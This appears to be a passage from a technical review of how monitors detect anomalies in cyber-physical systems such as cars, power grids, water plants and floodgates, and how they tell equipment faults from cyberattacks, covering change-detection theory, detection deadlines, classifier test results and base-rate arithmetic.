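"Worst case" means that the change comes when the running total is at zero, so detection takes longest. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) credits Lorden with proving in 1971 that no procedure does appreciably better than CUSUM by this measure when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal.

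With γ = 10,000, the logarithm is 9.2 and the delay is about 18 readings, compared with 300 for the Shewhart chart. But at ten readings a second, that γ means a false alarm about every 17 minutes, which few drivers would tolerate. Cutting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours of driving, 3,600 times fewer, would require a γ of 36 million but only roughly double the delay, to about 35 readings.

Weak signals take many more readings to detect. A shift of 0.1 provides 0.005 units of information per reading, and detecting it at γ = 10,000 takes about 1,840 readings. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of this size, which is too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM detected it after 60 readings with a threshold of 2, but that threshold is very low. Lowering it to 1 produced a false alarm at reading 112, before the real change at reading 500.

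### Detecting and diagnosing together

Nikiforov extended this theory to several possible causes in 1995. In his version, a procedure has to name a cause when it raises the alarm, so it can also fail by naming the wrong one. Premkumar, Kumar and Kuri (2011), in *Distributed Detection/Isolation Procedures for Quickest Event Detection in Large Extent Wireless Sensor Networks*, restate his theorem of 2003, which caps the probability of a wrong diagnosis at α. For the best procedure, the worst-case mean delay is at most about the larger of these two numbers:

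log(γ) / (information separating the causes from normal operation)

log(1/α) / (information separating the causes from each other)

In each case, the relevant information is that of the pair hardest to separate. The delay is the larger of the two numbers, not their sum, because the same readings serve both purposes.

If an attack would raise the average residual to 1.2 and the fault raises it to 1.0, the gap is 0.2, so each reading carries only 0.2²/2 = 0.02 units of information about which one is present. For a 1% error rate, log(1/α) is 4.6, so telling them apart takes 4.6/0.02 = 230 readings. The table converts this to distance for a car travelling at 30 metres a second and taking ten readings a second.

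| Task | Information per reading | Readings | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 0.72 | 13 | 1.3 s | 38 m |
| Detect the fault | 0.5 | 18 | 1.8 s | 55 m |
| Diagnose with 10% error | 0.02 | 115 | 11.5 s | 345 m |
| Diagnose with 1% error | 0.02 | 230 | 23 s | 690 m |
| Diagnose with 0.1% error | 0.02 | 345 | 35 s | 1,040 m |

A procedure that Lai published in 2000, which also works when readings depend on one another, makes the source of the delay easier to see. It keeps a CUSUM-like total for each cause and stops when the highest total exceeds both zero and every other total by a fixed margin. During a fault in this example, the fault's total rises by 0.50 per reading on average. The attack's total rises by 0.48, because readings around 1.0 fit the attack's average of 1.2 nearly as well. Both totals are soon far above zero, which makes it clear that something is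 wrong, but the fault's lead grows by only 0.02 per reading.

All these figures are first-order approximations, which become accurate only as false alarms and wrong diagnoses become very rare. A finer calculation puts the detection of the fault at about 15 readings instead of 18. The figure for diagnosis agrees with an older result. If the time when the trouble began is known, the monitor can choose between two causes with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, the average length of this test is also about log(1/α)/I. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer independent readings on average, so a better algorithm would not reduce the 230 by much. A test that always took the same number of readings would need about 540.

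If a monitor picked whichever cause fit better as soon as the alarm went off, after 18 readings, it would be wrong about one time in three.

The same car would travel only six metres during the 0.2-second delay in Roy and Dey's simulation. That delay is a poor guide here because it came mainly from the observer's start-up, not from noise.

### Where more information could come from

Information is proportional to the square of the gap between a fault and an attack, so halving the gap quadruples the time needed to tell them apart. If the gap is zero, longer observation doesn't help.

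The same arithmetic gives the time needed to tell a fault from an attack, based on the angle between their directions. Suppose two residuals have independent unit-variance noise, a fault shifts them by a total of 1, and an attacker can choose the size of the attack but not its direction. Diagnosis with a 1% error rate then takes about 30 readings if the two directions are 34 degrees apart, as in Roy and Dey's example, and about 1,200 if they are 5 degrees apart.

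Sampling faster helps only if the noise in the extra readings is independent of the noise in the earlier ones. Ten readings taken during the same gust of wind give little more information than one. A well-chosen additional measurement can help far more. Suppose a second residual rises by 1.0 in an attack and stays at zero in a fault. The information separating the two causes then increases from 0.02 to 0.52 per reading, and diagnosis takes about nine readings, half as many as detecting the fault. The plant-side detector of Xue and colleagues, which checks whether the right command has arrived, provides such a measurement for attacks on the communication link. Owners who want a quick diagnosis would probably do better to pay for such a measurement than for more computing power.

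The formulas also assume that the change persists and that the monitor has the exact distribution of readings under each cause. An attack that ends after two seconds leaves only 20 readings. *OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) uses samples in place of exact distributions. It takes residuals recorded during normal operation and during an attack, considers the family of distributions sufficiently close to each set of samples, and builds the CUSUM score from the two distributions, one from each family, that are hardest to tell apart. The paper proves an upper limit on the average delay, which grows roughly in proportion to the alarm threshold. The method requires recordings of residuals under attack, and the two families must not overlap. It has no category for faults, so a broken sensor would presumably set off the attack alarm.

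Most applications of the theory for several causes seem to be about locating a problem. Premkumar and colleagues use it to locate events such as a gas leak in the wall of a storage tank. Baba and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Quickest Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Distributed Process Tracking*, use it to find the compromised sensor in a network of sensors that share their estimates. Because errors spread through the shared estimates, one sensor can detect and identify an attack on another. Baba and Chattopadhyay assume that at most one sensor is under attack and, in the simpler version, that the defender knows the statistics of the false data.

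The mathematics allows engineers to use "fault" and "attack" as the competing causes, but they would first have to specify how the readings look under each, and an attacker has no reason to behave as they specified.

### The detection deadline

The acceptable delay depends on how soon the plant could come to harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate this delay while the system is running. They start from the most recent estimate of the plant's state that the monitor still treats as reliable. For each later step, they compute the reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in under any commands its actuators can carry out and any disturbances up to an assumed limit. The detection deadline is the last step before this set touches the unsafe region.

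Computing the exact set of states the plant could reach would take too long, so the method encloses the set in a box. Each edge of the box is the sum of where the plant would go by itself, the most that commands could add and the most that disturbances could add. The box is somewhat larger than the true set, so the calculated deadline may be earlier than necessary but never too late.

Suppose a car follows another at the same speed, 20 metres behind, and can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second every second. If a false reading causes full acceleration, the gap shrinks by 1.5t² metres in t seconds, and the cars collide after about 3.7 seconds. The fault in the earlier example can be detected before then, in 1.8 seconds, but diagnosing it takes 23 seconds. With a gap of 5 metres, the cars collide after about 1.8 seconds, so even detection would barely come before the collision.

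This deadline is the same whether dust, a corrupted weight or a forged reading misleads the controller, since none of them can cause more than full acceleration. It does not cover faults that change how the vehicle responds to the controller, such as a burst tyre, which could cause harm sooner.

The deadline depends on how much authority the controller has. If engineers capped the acceleration at 1 metre per second every second, using up the 20 metres would take 6.3 seconds. This gives a fairly precise meaning to the argument that fast detection matters more as systems decide more for themselves, because a wider range of permitted commands enlarges the reachable set and brings the deadline forward. A sophisticated AI model with tightly limited commands can therefore leave more time than a crude controller with full access to the throttle.

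### Detectors that adapt to the deadline

Zhang and colleagues' detector averages the residual over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. A long window smooths out noise but also dilutes a new anomaly with older, normal readings. They therefore set the window length equal to the deadline, up to a maximum. When the deadline moves closer and the window shrinks, some readings would drop out before the detector had finished checking them, so it checks those again with the shorter window.

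The maximum window length was chosen using a simulated attack on an aircraft's pitch control that lasted 0.3 seconds, or 15 steps. Windows of up to 35 steps detected the attack in all 100 runs. A 40-step window missed it in three runs, which was accepted in return for fewer false alarms.

They then compared the adaptive window with a fixed one on five simulated systems. In each system they tested three kinds of sensor attack (false values, delayed readings and replayed recordings), with 100 runs of each. The table combines the results for all three, so every entry is out of 300 runs. A run counts as having too many false alarms if its false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit.

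| System | Missed deadline, adaptive | Missed deadline, fixed | Too many false alarms, adaptive | Too many false alarms, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch | 0 | 293 | 110 | 52 |
| Vehicle turning | 86 | 170 | 124 | 8 |
| Electrical circuit | 0 | 230 | 71 | 52 |
| Motor position | 3 | 194 | 88 | 53 |
| Quadrotor drone | 7 | 245 | 85 | 59 |

Over all 1,500 runs, the adaptive detector missed the deadline in 6% and the fixed one in 75%. The gap partly reflects the choice of fixed window, since a shorter one would have missed fewer deadlines but raised more false alarms. The adaptive detector made the same trade-off, raising too many false alarms in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed one. Its false alarms came when the system was close to the unsafe region and the window was short, so the alarms would be least reliable when an operator had the least time to check them.

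The adaptive detector missed 86 deadlines in the turning vehicle, 76 of them when readings were delayed. Zhang and colleagues attribute its misses to attacks with a negligible effect on the plant. That is plausible, because delaying a nearly constant reading changes little, but a detector that misses 76 deadlines out of 100 is far from guaranteeing detection in time.

Another test used a model car that drove in a straight line at 4 metres a second and measured its speed 20 times a second. Any speed below 2 metres a second counted as unsafe. An attack added 2.5 metres a second to the reading, so the controller slowed the car down. The adaptive detector raised the alarm at the first step after the attack began, while a detector with a fixed window of 30 steps raised it only after the car had entered the unsafe range. The false reading was large and sudden, which is the easiest kind to catch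 with a short window.

*Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Akowuah and Kong, describes another way to adjust a detector's speed. Its CUSUM detector subtracts an adjustable amount, the drift, from the size of each residual before adding it to a running total. With a steady residual of 1 and a threshold of 10, the alarm comes after about 20 steps if the drift is 0.5 and about 11 if it is 0.1. The system lowers the drift as the deadline gets closer to speed up detection. A neural network trained on real car data predicts the normal readings, relying on the way quantities such as wheel speed and engine speed rise and fall together.

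Calculating a reachable set requires equations that describe the machine, which its owners may not have if it is complicated. Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong, in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, note that one method of estimating the set from data took 39 minutes in an experiment, which is too slow to use on the road. They instead forecast the sensor readings with a standard statistical model and look for when the forecast enters the unsafe region. This is much faster, but the forecast follows only the likely path and leaves out the worst case that a reachable set would include. A forecast based on steady driving would not show sudden full acceleration, for example, so the estimated deadline could be too late.

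### Leaving time to recover

An alarm one step before a collision meets the deadline of Zhang and colleagues but doesn't prevent the collision, unless engineers have included a generous margin in the unsafe region. In the two-car example, suppose the follower can brake at 6 metres per second squared. After t seconds of full acceleration it has used 1.5t² metres of the gap, and braking back to the other car's speed uses another 0.75t². The total reaches 20 metres at 3.0 seconds. The latest useful alarm is therefore at 3.0 seconds rather than 3.7, and earlier still if the brakes take time to respond.

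Xu, Chen and colleagues build this reserve into the detector in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*. At each step, their program checks whether some sequence of commands could still bring the plant back to a target region without passing through an unsafe state, then repeats the check for the next few steps. In their experiments, the detector became more sensitive when recovery would not remain possible for at least three steps ahead.

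Since the sensors may be under attack, the program cannot rely on them for the plant's true state and has to work with a range of possible states. The alarm threshold helps to limit this range. As long as no alarm has gone off, the recent residuals add up to less than the threshold, which limits how far an attacker can have moved the true state from the estimate. Lowering the threshold narrows the range and makes recovery easier to guarantee. A slower calculation every few steps stops the range from growing without limit. This calculation assumes that the attacker has tampered with the smallest number of sensors that would explain the data.

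Xu and colleagues simulated a platoon of four vehicles, a car keeping its lane and an aircraft's pitch control, each under the same three kinds of attack. Their detector kept the three-step reserve in all 100 runs of each of the nine combinations. A detector with a fixed window failed to keep it in 59 to 95 of the 100 runs, and an ordinary CUSUM detector failed in 37 to 77.

This did not always lead to more false alarms. In the platoon and lane-keeping simulations, the new detector had a lower false-alarm rate than either rival because it relaxes its threshold when there is time to spare. For the aircraft, it had the highest rate in two of the three attack scenarios. False alarms also increase steeply when margins are tight. In the platoon, doubling the noise and halving the width of the target region raised the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 53%.

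They also drove a small four-wheeled vehicle around a circular track and falsified its motion sensor readings. With the fixed window, the alarm came while the vehicle was still on the track, but too late to keep it from hitting an obstacle as it tried to recover. With the new detector, the alarm came earlier and the vehicle returned to its path.

The guarantee holds for attacks on sensors when the physical system otherwise behaves as its model predicts. If part of the system had broken, the recovery commands would be based on a wrong model, and the manoeuvre that rescues a car from a false sensor reading might not rescue one with a damaged steering rack. An early alarm is needed in both cases, but the choice of response depends on the cause.

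### Time limits in cars and industrial plants

Safety engineers set time limits at the design stage. In ISO 26262, the car-industry standard, the limit is the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. Chemical works, refineries and similar plants use the process safety time, which runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the protective system does nothing. The sensor, the logic and the closing valve must together finish responding within that time, and a common rule of thumb allows them half of it.

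| | Fault-tolerant time interval | Process safety time | Deadline of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | when the fault occurs | when the process or its control fails | at the last trusted estimate |
| Clock stops | at a possible hazardous event | at the hazardous event | before the plant could become unsafe |
| When engineers calculate it | during design | during design | the program does so at every step |
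| Typical length | fractions of a second to seconds | seconds to hours | depends on the current state |

A fixed deadline has to be short enough for the worst situation, so the system must react just as fast on an empty road. A deadline that the program recalculates can be longer when there is room, but this requires extra software that can itself fail or be attacked.

Plants have longer process safety times than cars, which can leave enough time to diagnose a fault before responding. In a storage tank with 60 cm of room left, for example, a blocked outlet that raises the level by 2 cm a minute gives a process safety time of 30 minutes. If the gauge takes one reading a second, and the signals are as strong as in the earlier example, the monitor detects the fault after 18 seconds. It can tell the fault from an attack with a 1% error rate after 230 readings, or just under four minutes. Even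 if the protective system may use only half of the 30 minutes, more than ten minutes remain to close a valve. A diagnosis that needs 230 readings is useless to the driver of a car 20 metres behind another, but it could help the tank's operator choose the right response.

Neither the fault-tolerant time interval nor the process safety time includes time to find out whether somebody caused the failure. An attacker can also make either figure an overestimate. Designers who assume the worst situation have allowed for an attacker who waits for the most dangerous moment. But they mostly analyse faults one at a time or in small combinations, and someone who blocks the tank's outlet, opens its inlet and freezes the level reading at the same time could leave much less than 30 minutes.

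## Laboratory tests of systems that label events as faults or attacks

The formulas for diagnosis require a description of how the readings look under each cause. Machine-learning classifiers learn this from labelled examples. Researchers record or simulate a plant in normal operation, during faults and during attacks, train a classifier on part of the data and count how often it labels the rest correctly. Accuracies above 95% are common. Accuracy will probably be lower in a working plant, partly because many of the tests are easy and partly because attacks probably make up a much smaller share of anomalies there than in the laboratory.

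### Classifiers that use only physical measurements

Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that most detection research relies on physical measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow. In a power grid, the measurements are voltages and currents. Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, simulated a small grid with solar panels, a battery and conventional generators, and trained twelve classifiers to sort each reading into one of 18 classes: normal operation, eleven kinds of short circuit and six attacks. Four of the attacks changed the ratio that software uses to convert an instrument's output into a grid current or voltage. The other two used a false GPS signal to disrupt the timing of a measuring unit.

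The best classifiers labelled 99.88% of the test readings correctly, but the test was easy. The recording lasts 22 seconds and contains each fault and attack once, for half a second. At 4,800 readings a second, each event yields 2,400 readings, of which 80% were used for training and 20% for testing. Almost every test reading was therefore taken a fifth of a millisecond before or after a training reading from the same event, so a classifier could score well by memorizing 17 events. Abukhousa and colleagues also consider these scores inflated, but they attribute this to the balance of the classes and the absence of transient noise.

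The second test was harder and used a separate six-second recording with three short circuits and two attacks, each lasting about 0.2 seconds. The program averaged each classifier's output over one cycle of the alternating current and gave no answer if the confidence was below 60%. The table shows six of the twelve classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy in the first test | Accuracy during anomalies in the second test, when it gave an answer | Share of readings with an answer |
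|---|---|---|---|
| Largest neural network | 99.88% | 99.69% | 98.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 99.85% | 99.57% | 95.7% |
| Support vector machine | 99.86% | 92.98% | 95.9% |
| Random forest | 99.88% | 100% | 48.7% |
| Extra trees | 99.69% | 100% | 10.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 73.54% | 100% | 9.9% |

The extra-trees classifier made no mistakes, but it gave answers for only about 0.65 of the six seconds. Naive Bayes, which was wrong about a quarter of the time in the first test, also reached 100% accuracy during anomalies because it gave so few answers. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of readings received an answer.

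The results also don't show how often a classifier mistook a fault for an attack or the reverse. Many of the errors may have been between one type of short circuit and another, which wouldn't affect whether an event was correctly labelled a fault or an attack. One type, a short circuit between two lines and the ground, reduced the average accuracy of some classifiers to 40%. The recording had only two attacks, too few to reliably measure how often faults and attacks were confused.

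The neural network identified events in under 15 milliseconds. Including computing time, the average delay was about 60 milliseconds, slightly over the 50-millisecond limit Abukhousa and colleagues give for protective relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line. The delay is much shorter than the 23 seconds in the earlier car example because a short circuit changes the currents so strongly that each reading provides a lot of information.

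In this dataset, "attack" effectively means a wrong conversion ratio or a wrong clock, so even a classifier with a perfect score could not tell whether the error was deliberate. A technician who typed in the wrong ratio by mistake would produce the same readings as an attacker who changed it, and the classifier would presumably label both as attacks.

### "Measurement" and "cyber" anomalies

The labels in another recent test are easier to misread. *Unifying Explainable Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis in Dynamical Systems* (Sun, Blum and Venkitasubramaniam, 2025) divides anomalies into two types. A measurement anomaly is a wrong reading of a variable whose true value is unaffected. A cyber anomaly changes the variable itself and spreads to whatever depends on it.

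The program first learns from normal data how strongly each variable influences the others. When an anomaly occurs, it retrains on 500 anomalous samples and compares the two sets of influences. It reports a measurement anomaly if most of the largest changes involve a single variable, and a cyber anomaly if they are spread over several.

Sun and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems of 20 variables each, based on equations for competing species, a simplified atmosphere, and substances that react and spread. The program chose the right type in 91.6% to 97.4% of cases. It put the variable where the trouble began at the top of its ranking in 67% to 98% of cases, and did worst on the competing species. The researchers could not compare the type labels with another method's because they had defined the types themselves.

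The two types, measurement anomaly and cyber anomaly, describe how a disturbance spreads, regardless of whether anyone intended it. Sun and colleagues mention false data injection, in which an attacker inserts made-up values, as a possible source of a cyber anomaly, but their power grid example is a fault that spreads from one substation to others. By this definition, a burst pipe that drained several tanks would be a cyber anomaly, and an intruder who altered only the number on an operator's screen would cause a measurement anomaly. The type can also depend on how the reading is used. A false tank level that goes only into a log stays local, while the same level sent to a controller may start a pump and affect the next tank.

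The distinction can still help an operator decide how urgent a problem is, since a disturbance that spreads usually needs attention sooner. But collecting 500 samples at one reading a second would take more than eight minutes, and the retraining would come after that.

*Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (Steude, Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the subsystem where a problem began, but not the type of cause. The method needs data from normal operation, a list of which sensors belong to which subsystem, and a map of which subsystems can disturb which others. A neural network marks the subsystems that behave abnormally. A second program then scores each possible origin, mainly by how many abnormal subsystems it could have affected and how close it is to them. This produces a list of likely origins, which an investigator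 can check for signs of wear or tampering. In simulations, the list included the true origin in 82% of cases. The researchers also tried the method on data from Secure Water Treatment, a real water-treatment system.

### Tracing a value through the control software

When a wrong number reaches a controller, physical measurements alone often can't show where between the sensor and the controller it became wrong, but software and network records can. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both to diagnose problems in distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels, household batteries and electric cars, which a utility coordinates through a management program.

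Protective devices miss some faults in solar panels. In weak sunlight, for example, a short circuit between two lines may not produce enough current to melt the fuse. If a monitor reports an odd measurement, an analyst has to work out whether a missed fault or an attack caused it. According to Ahsan and colleagues, analysts in the industry now do this largely by hand, combining the results of several tools.

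The method adapts taint analysis, a technique from software security that tracks data from an outside source through a program. Suppose a program reads x from the network and then computes z = x and w = y + z, where y is a constant. Then z and w are tainted because they depend on x, but y is not tainted.

Standard taint analysis starts from a known place in the code, which an incident report rarely contains. The report does contain a suspicious measurement, such as a device's power output, so the method starts instead from the variable that holds this measurement. It traces the data backwards to the point where they entered the program, and forwards to the point where the program sends a command to the device. This produces a graph whose nodes are variables, expressions and function calls, and whose arrows show the dependencies between them.

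The program then prunes the graph. It scores each node by its role in the code, removes the less important ones and reconnects the arrows so that the paths remain complete. In the first test case, this reduced the graph from 57 nodes to 41. An analyst then uses the recorded sequence of events to choose the path relevant to the incident.

Along that path, the program looks for patterns in the records. Each value that enters or leaves the management program should appear in the field measurement, the captured network packet and the management program's log. The method checks whether the three agree and whether the value is unusual compared with a histogram of values from normal operation.

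Values computed inside the program appear only in its log. The method checks whether each change in these values follows from the one before. If a power reading is far too high, a number calculated from it should also be too high, and the method counts this as an expected deviation. If the input is normal but the result is not, the deviation is unexpected and something has probably changed inside the program. Programs don't log every intermediate result, so some nodes remain unknown. Ahsan and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because a corrupted value will affect later nodes that do appear in the log.

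### The five test cases

The table gives the cases in simplified form. The numbers are the magnitude of an electrical measurement, rounded to whole numbers.

| Case | True cause | Field measurement | Network packet | Inside the program | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system fault | 1,972,302, far outside the normal range | same | changes as expected | system fault |
| 2 | false data injection | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | changes as expected | false data injection |
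| 3 | memory corruption attack | normal | same | unexpected change in reactive power | memory corruption |
| 4 | memory corruption attack | 1,243,590, somewhat unusual | same | unexpected change in active power | memory corruption |
| 5 | system fault, plus a tampered packet | 1,972,302, far outside the normal range | 1,896,739 | changes as expected | false data injection |

In the first case, all three records show the same abnormal value and the program handles it correctly, so the problem must have begun in the physical equipment. In the second, the value changes between the field device and the network. In the third, the readings start out normal and become wrong only in the program's memory.

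The fourth case shows why the method needs both kinds of check. The measurement is somewhat unusual and is the same in all three records, so an analyst who looked only at the measurement and the network traffic would probably blame the equipment. The unexpected change further along the path shows that it was an attack.

Ahsan and colleagues designed the fifth case to make the method fail. The equipment has the same abnormal reading as in the first case, but an attacker lowers the value in the network packet by about 4%. Because the three records no longer agree, they don't match the pattern for a system fault, and the analyst concludes that the cause is false data injection. The analyst is right about the tampering but misses the equipment fault, so an operator who acted on this conclusion might search for an intruder and leave a dangerous fault in place. A rule that checked the field measurement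 separately could have reported both problems.

In all five cases the method identifies the stage at which a number went wrong, not why it went wrong. If an attacker manipulated the sensor itself, all three records would agree on the false value, as in the first case, and the method would report a system fault. A worn memory chip that flipped a bit could produce the pattern of the third case, which the method would report as an attack.

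The test also has only five constructed cases, which can't give an accuracy rate. The code comes from a public repository and the normal values from a log kept by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, but the researchers constructed the sequences of events. An analyst still chooses the path and draws the conclusion. Ahsan and colleagues plan to build a larger benchmark with an industry partner.

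### Network traffic in a water testbed

*CyPhERS* (Müller, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combined physical and network data from a laboratory water system with eight tanks and four controllers. The recordings contain 20 attacks and nine faults. In eight attacks, the attacker intercepted the tank levels sent between two devices and changed them. Five flooded a device with requests until it lost its connection, and seven scanned a controller for weaknesses. The faults were three leaks and six breakdowns of sensors or pumps.

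CyPhERS learns only from data recorded during normal operation, in this case just under an hour. It forecasts each tank level and several features of each device's network traffic, such as the number of packets per second. It raises a flag when the average error over the last ten seconds is at least 1.5 times the largest average error in a normal test period. Each flag records whether the value is too high or too low, and whether the data have frozen or gone missing. An operator then compares the pattern of flags with a set of rules. The table shows the most general rules.

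| Flags in physical data | Flags in network data | Sign of malicious activity | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | physical failure |
| no | yes | no | failure of the network or a device |
| no | yes | yes | cyberattack |
| yes | yes | no | network or device failure with physical effects |
| yes | yes | yes | cyberattack with physical effects |

Contact with an unknown device, or an unusual connection request from a known one, might be a sign of malicious activity. During one attack, for example, two controllers exchanged traffic with an unknown device while one tank overfilled and the next ran low. A leak between two tanks also left one level too low and the other too high, but the network traffic was normal.

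In the first of three test scenarios, the network flags appeared before the physical process changed in all five attacks on the exchanged tank-level data. Network data can therefore give an earlier alarm as well as a better diagnosis. In the second scenario, a comparison monitor that used only physical data detected one such attack much later, because that data did not show the attack until the water levels changed.

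Müller and colleagues report that the patterns identified all the types of attack and fault in the recordings, but they give no accuracy figure because some of the dataset's labels were wrong. One label placed an attack on the connection between a controller and a flow sensor, but those two devices don't communicate with each other. In the third scenario, three tanks behaved abnormally throughout, but the dataset had no label for this. A classifier trained on these labels would have learned the mistakes, and some of its correct answers would have been marked as errors when its accuracy was measured.

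The rules depend heavily on the sign of malicious activity. In the testbed, the researchers launched the attacks from an extra computer that had never appeared in normal operation. A technician who connected a new laptop might leave a similar trace. An intruder who took over the operator's own workstation and sent ordinary-looking commands might leave none. Someone who drilled a hole in a tank would cause flags only in the physical data, so CyPhERS would correctly classify the hole as a physical failure but would not identify it as deliberate.

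The system also repeats a short, regular cycle, which makes it easy to forecast. Müller and colleagues expect more difficulty with plants that depend on weather or human behaviour, including power systems.

### Expert judgement in place of attack data

Real attack data are scarce. In the Dutch floodgate sector, for example, experts reported few or no attacks on their systems, and the records of attacks and technical failures are confidential. Researchers therefore used expert judgement to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each node. Once some of the other nodes are known, a program can calculate how likely a cause is.

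The floodgate network covers one problem, a sensor that sends wrong water levels. A false level could close the gate unnecessarily and delay ships, or open it and cause a flood. Five of the network's eight background factors, such as easy physical access to the sensor or a missing integrity check on its data, point towards an attack. The other three, such as poor maintenance, point towards a technical failure.

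Eight factors that can each be present or absent allow 256 combinations, too many to ask experts about. The researchers reduced this to nine questions by assuming that each factor acts independently:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the strengths of the factors present that point towards an attack, d₁, d₂ and so on are the strengths of those that point towards a failure, and v₀ allows for unlisted causes of an attack. In an invented example, v₀ is 0.1, easy physical access has a strength of 0.4 and easy network access has a strength of 0.3. The first bracket is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. If the sensor is also poorly maintained, a factor that points towards a failure with a strength of 0.5, the probability of an attack falls to 0.31.

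Test results then change this figure. Suppose a second sensor also gives wrong levels, and experts consider this three times as likely in an attack as in a failure. The odds of an attack triple, which raises the probability from 0.31 to about 0.57. Other results make a failure more likely, such as the sensor giving correct readings again after cleaning.

Unlike the classifiers above, this approach uses evidence from outside the control loop. But it assigns a higher attack probability to every failure of a sensor beside a public path, whatever the cause. A second sensor of the same type in the same dirty water might well fail for the same reason as the first.

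The researchers gave equal weight to the ten experts who supplied the network's probabilities. They demonstrated the network on two made-up scenarios, one with signs of neglect and one with signs of intrusion, and it gave the expected answer in both. This shows that the network reproduces the experts' reasoning, but nobody has measured how often that reasoning is right.

In *Bayesian Network-based Reasoning for Assisting the Differentiation between Cyberattacks and Undetected Faults*, Ahsan, Zhu and Liu used the same technique to replace the analyst's final step in the tracing method. Their network takes the matched patterns as evidence and gives a probability for each of three causes. They tested it on the first four of the five cases.

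| Case | True cause | System fault | False data injection | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system fault | 78% | 55% | 31% |
| 2 | false data injection | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| 3 | memory corruption | 19% | 29% | 75% |
| 4 | memory corruption | 50% | 24% | 69% |

The true cause has the highest probability in each case, but the margins are modest. The figures in a row don't add up to 100% because the network estimates the probability of each cause separately. This allows for a fault and an attack occurring together, but it makes the result harder to use. In the first case, for example, an operator would see a 55% probability of false data injection even though there is no attack.

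Experts also estimated the probabilities in this network's tables. For instance, the probability of a deviation in one part of the system is 90% if a pattern is present there and 20% if it is absent. The researchers found that the results were sensitive to small changes in these probabilities and in the evidence. With margins as small as those in the fourth case, a different but equally reasonable set of probabilities might reverse the result.

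### What scripted attacks leave out

The researchers decided in advance what the attacker would do in these tests, so the attacker didn't study the classifier or change tactics after a failed attempt. A real attacker might choose an attack that resembles a fault, which control theory shows is possible in many plants. The fifth case of Ahsan and colleagues is an exception, where changing a single field in a packet was enough to mislead the method.

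Most of the systems also choose from a fixed list of causes. A classifier trained on 18 classes has no label for a new kind of attack, so it will either assign the closest existing label or, if its confidence is low enough, give no answer. Abukhousa and colleagues also warn that a classifier typically needs retraining when a grid's layout or operating conditions change.

CyPhERS handles new events better because it learns only what is normal. It flagged a disturbance in the traffic of all four controllers that the dataset's labels did not include. The general rules suggested a network failure, since there were no signs of malicious activity or physical effects. Nobody can check this diagnosis without a correct label.

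Another weakness of methods that rely on logs is that an attacker may be able to change the logs. Someone who controls the server that runs the management program could rewrite the program's log so that every change looked expected. Keeping the network recordings on a separate machine would make this harder, because the attacker would have to alter both sets of records consistently. Müller and colleagues suggest running the monitors on devices close to the equipment, where they are less exposed to data that an attacker has falsified on its way to a central computer.

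None of these tests includes an AI model that controls the plant and makes a mistake of its own. Covering that case would require at least one more class.

### How often an "attack" label would be right

Suppose a hypothetical classifier labels 95% of attacks and 95% of faults correctly, and 2% of a plant's anomalies are attacks. Out of 1,000 anomalies, 20 are attacks and 980 are faults or data errors. The classifier correctly labels 19 of the 20 attacks, but it also labels 49 of the other 980 anomalies (5%) as attacks. Only 19 of the 68 anomalies labelled as attacks, or about 28%, really are attacks.

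The table shows that the result depends strongly on how common attacks are. Its last two rows use the proportions of attacks in the datasets described above. Six of the 17 kinds of anomaly in the grid recording of Abukhousa and colleagues are attacks, as are 20 of the 29 labelled events in the water testbed.

| Share of anomalies that are attacks | "Attack" label right, 95% accuracy | "Attack" label right, 99% accuracy |
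|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 33% |
| 2% | 28% | 67% |
| 10% | 68% | 92% |
| 35% (grid recording) | 91% | 98% |
| 69% (water testbed) | 98% | more than 99% |

With the same error rates, the classifier could therefore be right about 98% of its "attack" labels in the water testbed and 28% in a working plant. If researchers published the two error rates separately, along with the mix of events in the test, a plant owner could do this calculation with local figures.

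A label that is right 28% of the time can still be useful to an investigator, who could check only the 68 anomalies labelled as attacks, find 19 of the 20 attacks and avoid 932 other investigations. The label is a much worse basis for automatic action, because an automatic response to attacks would be wrong 49 times out of 68. Xue and colleagues warn that confusing faults with attacks can lead to corrective actions that make the damage worse.

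"Fault" labels are correct far more often, in 931 of 932 cases, but labelling every anomaly a fault would already be right 98% of the time. The result for "fault" labels also depends on attackers behaving as they did in the test. If they imitated faults and the classifier caught only half of the attacks, it would label ten attacks in every 1,000 anomalies as faults, and only about 17% of its "attack" labels would be correct.

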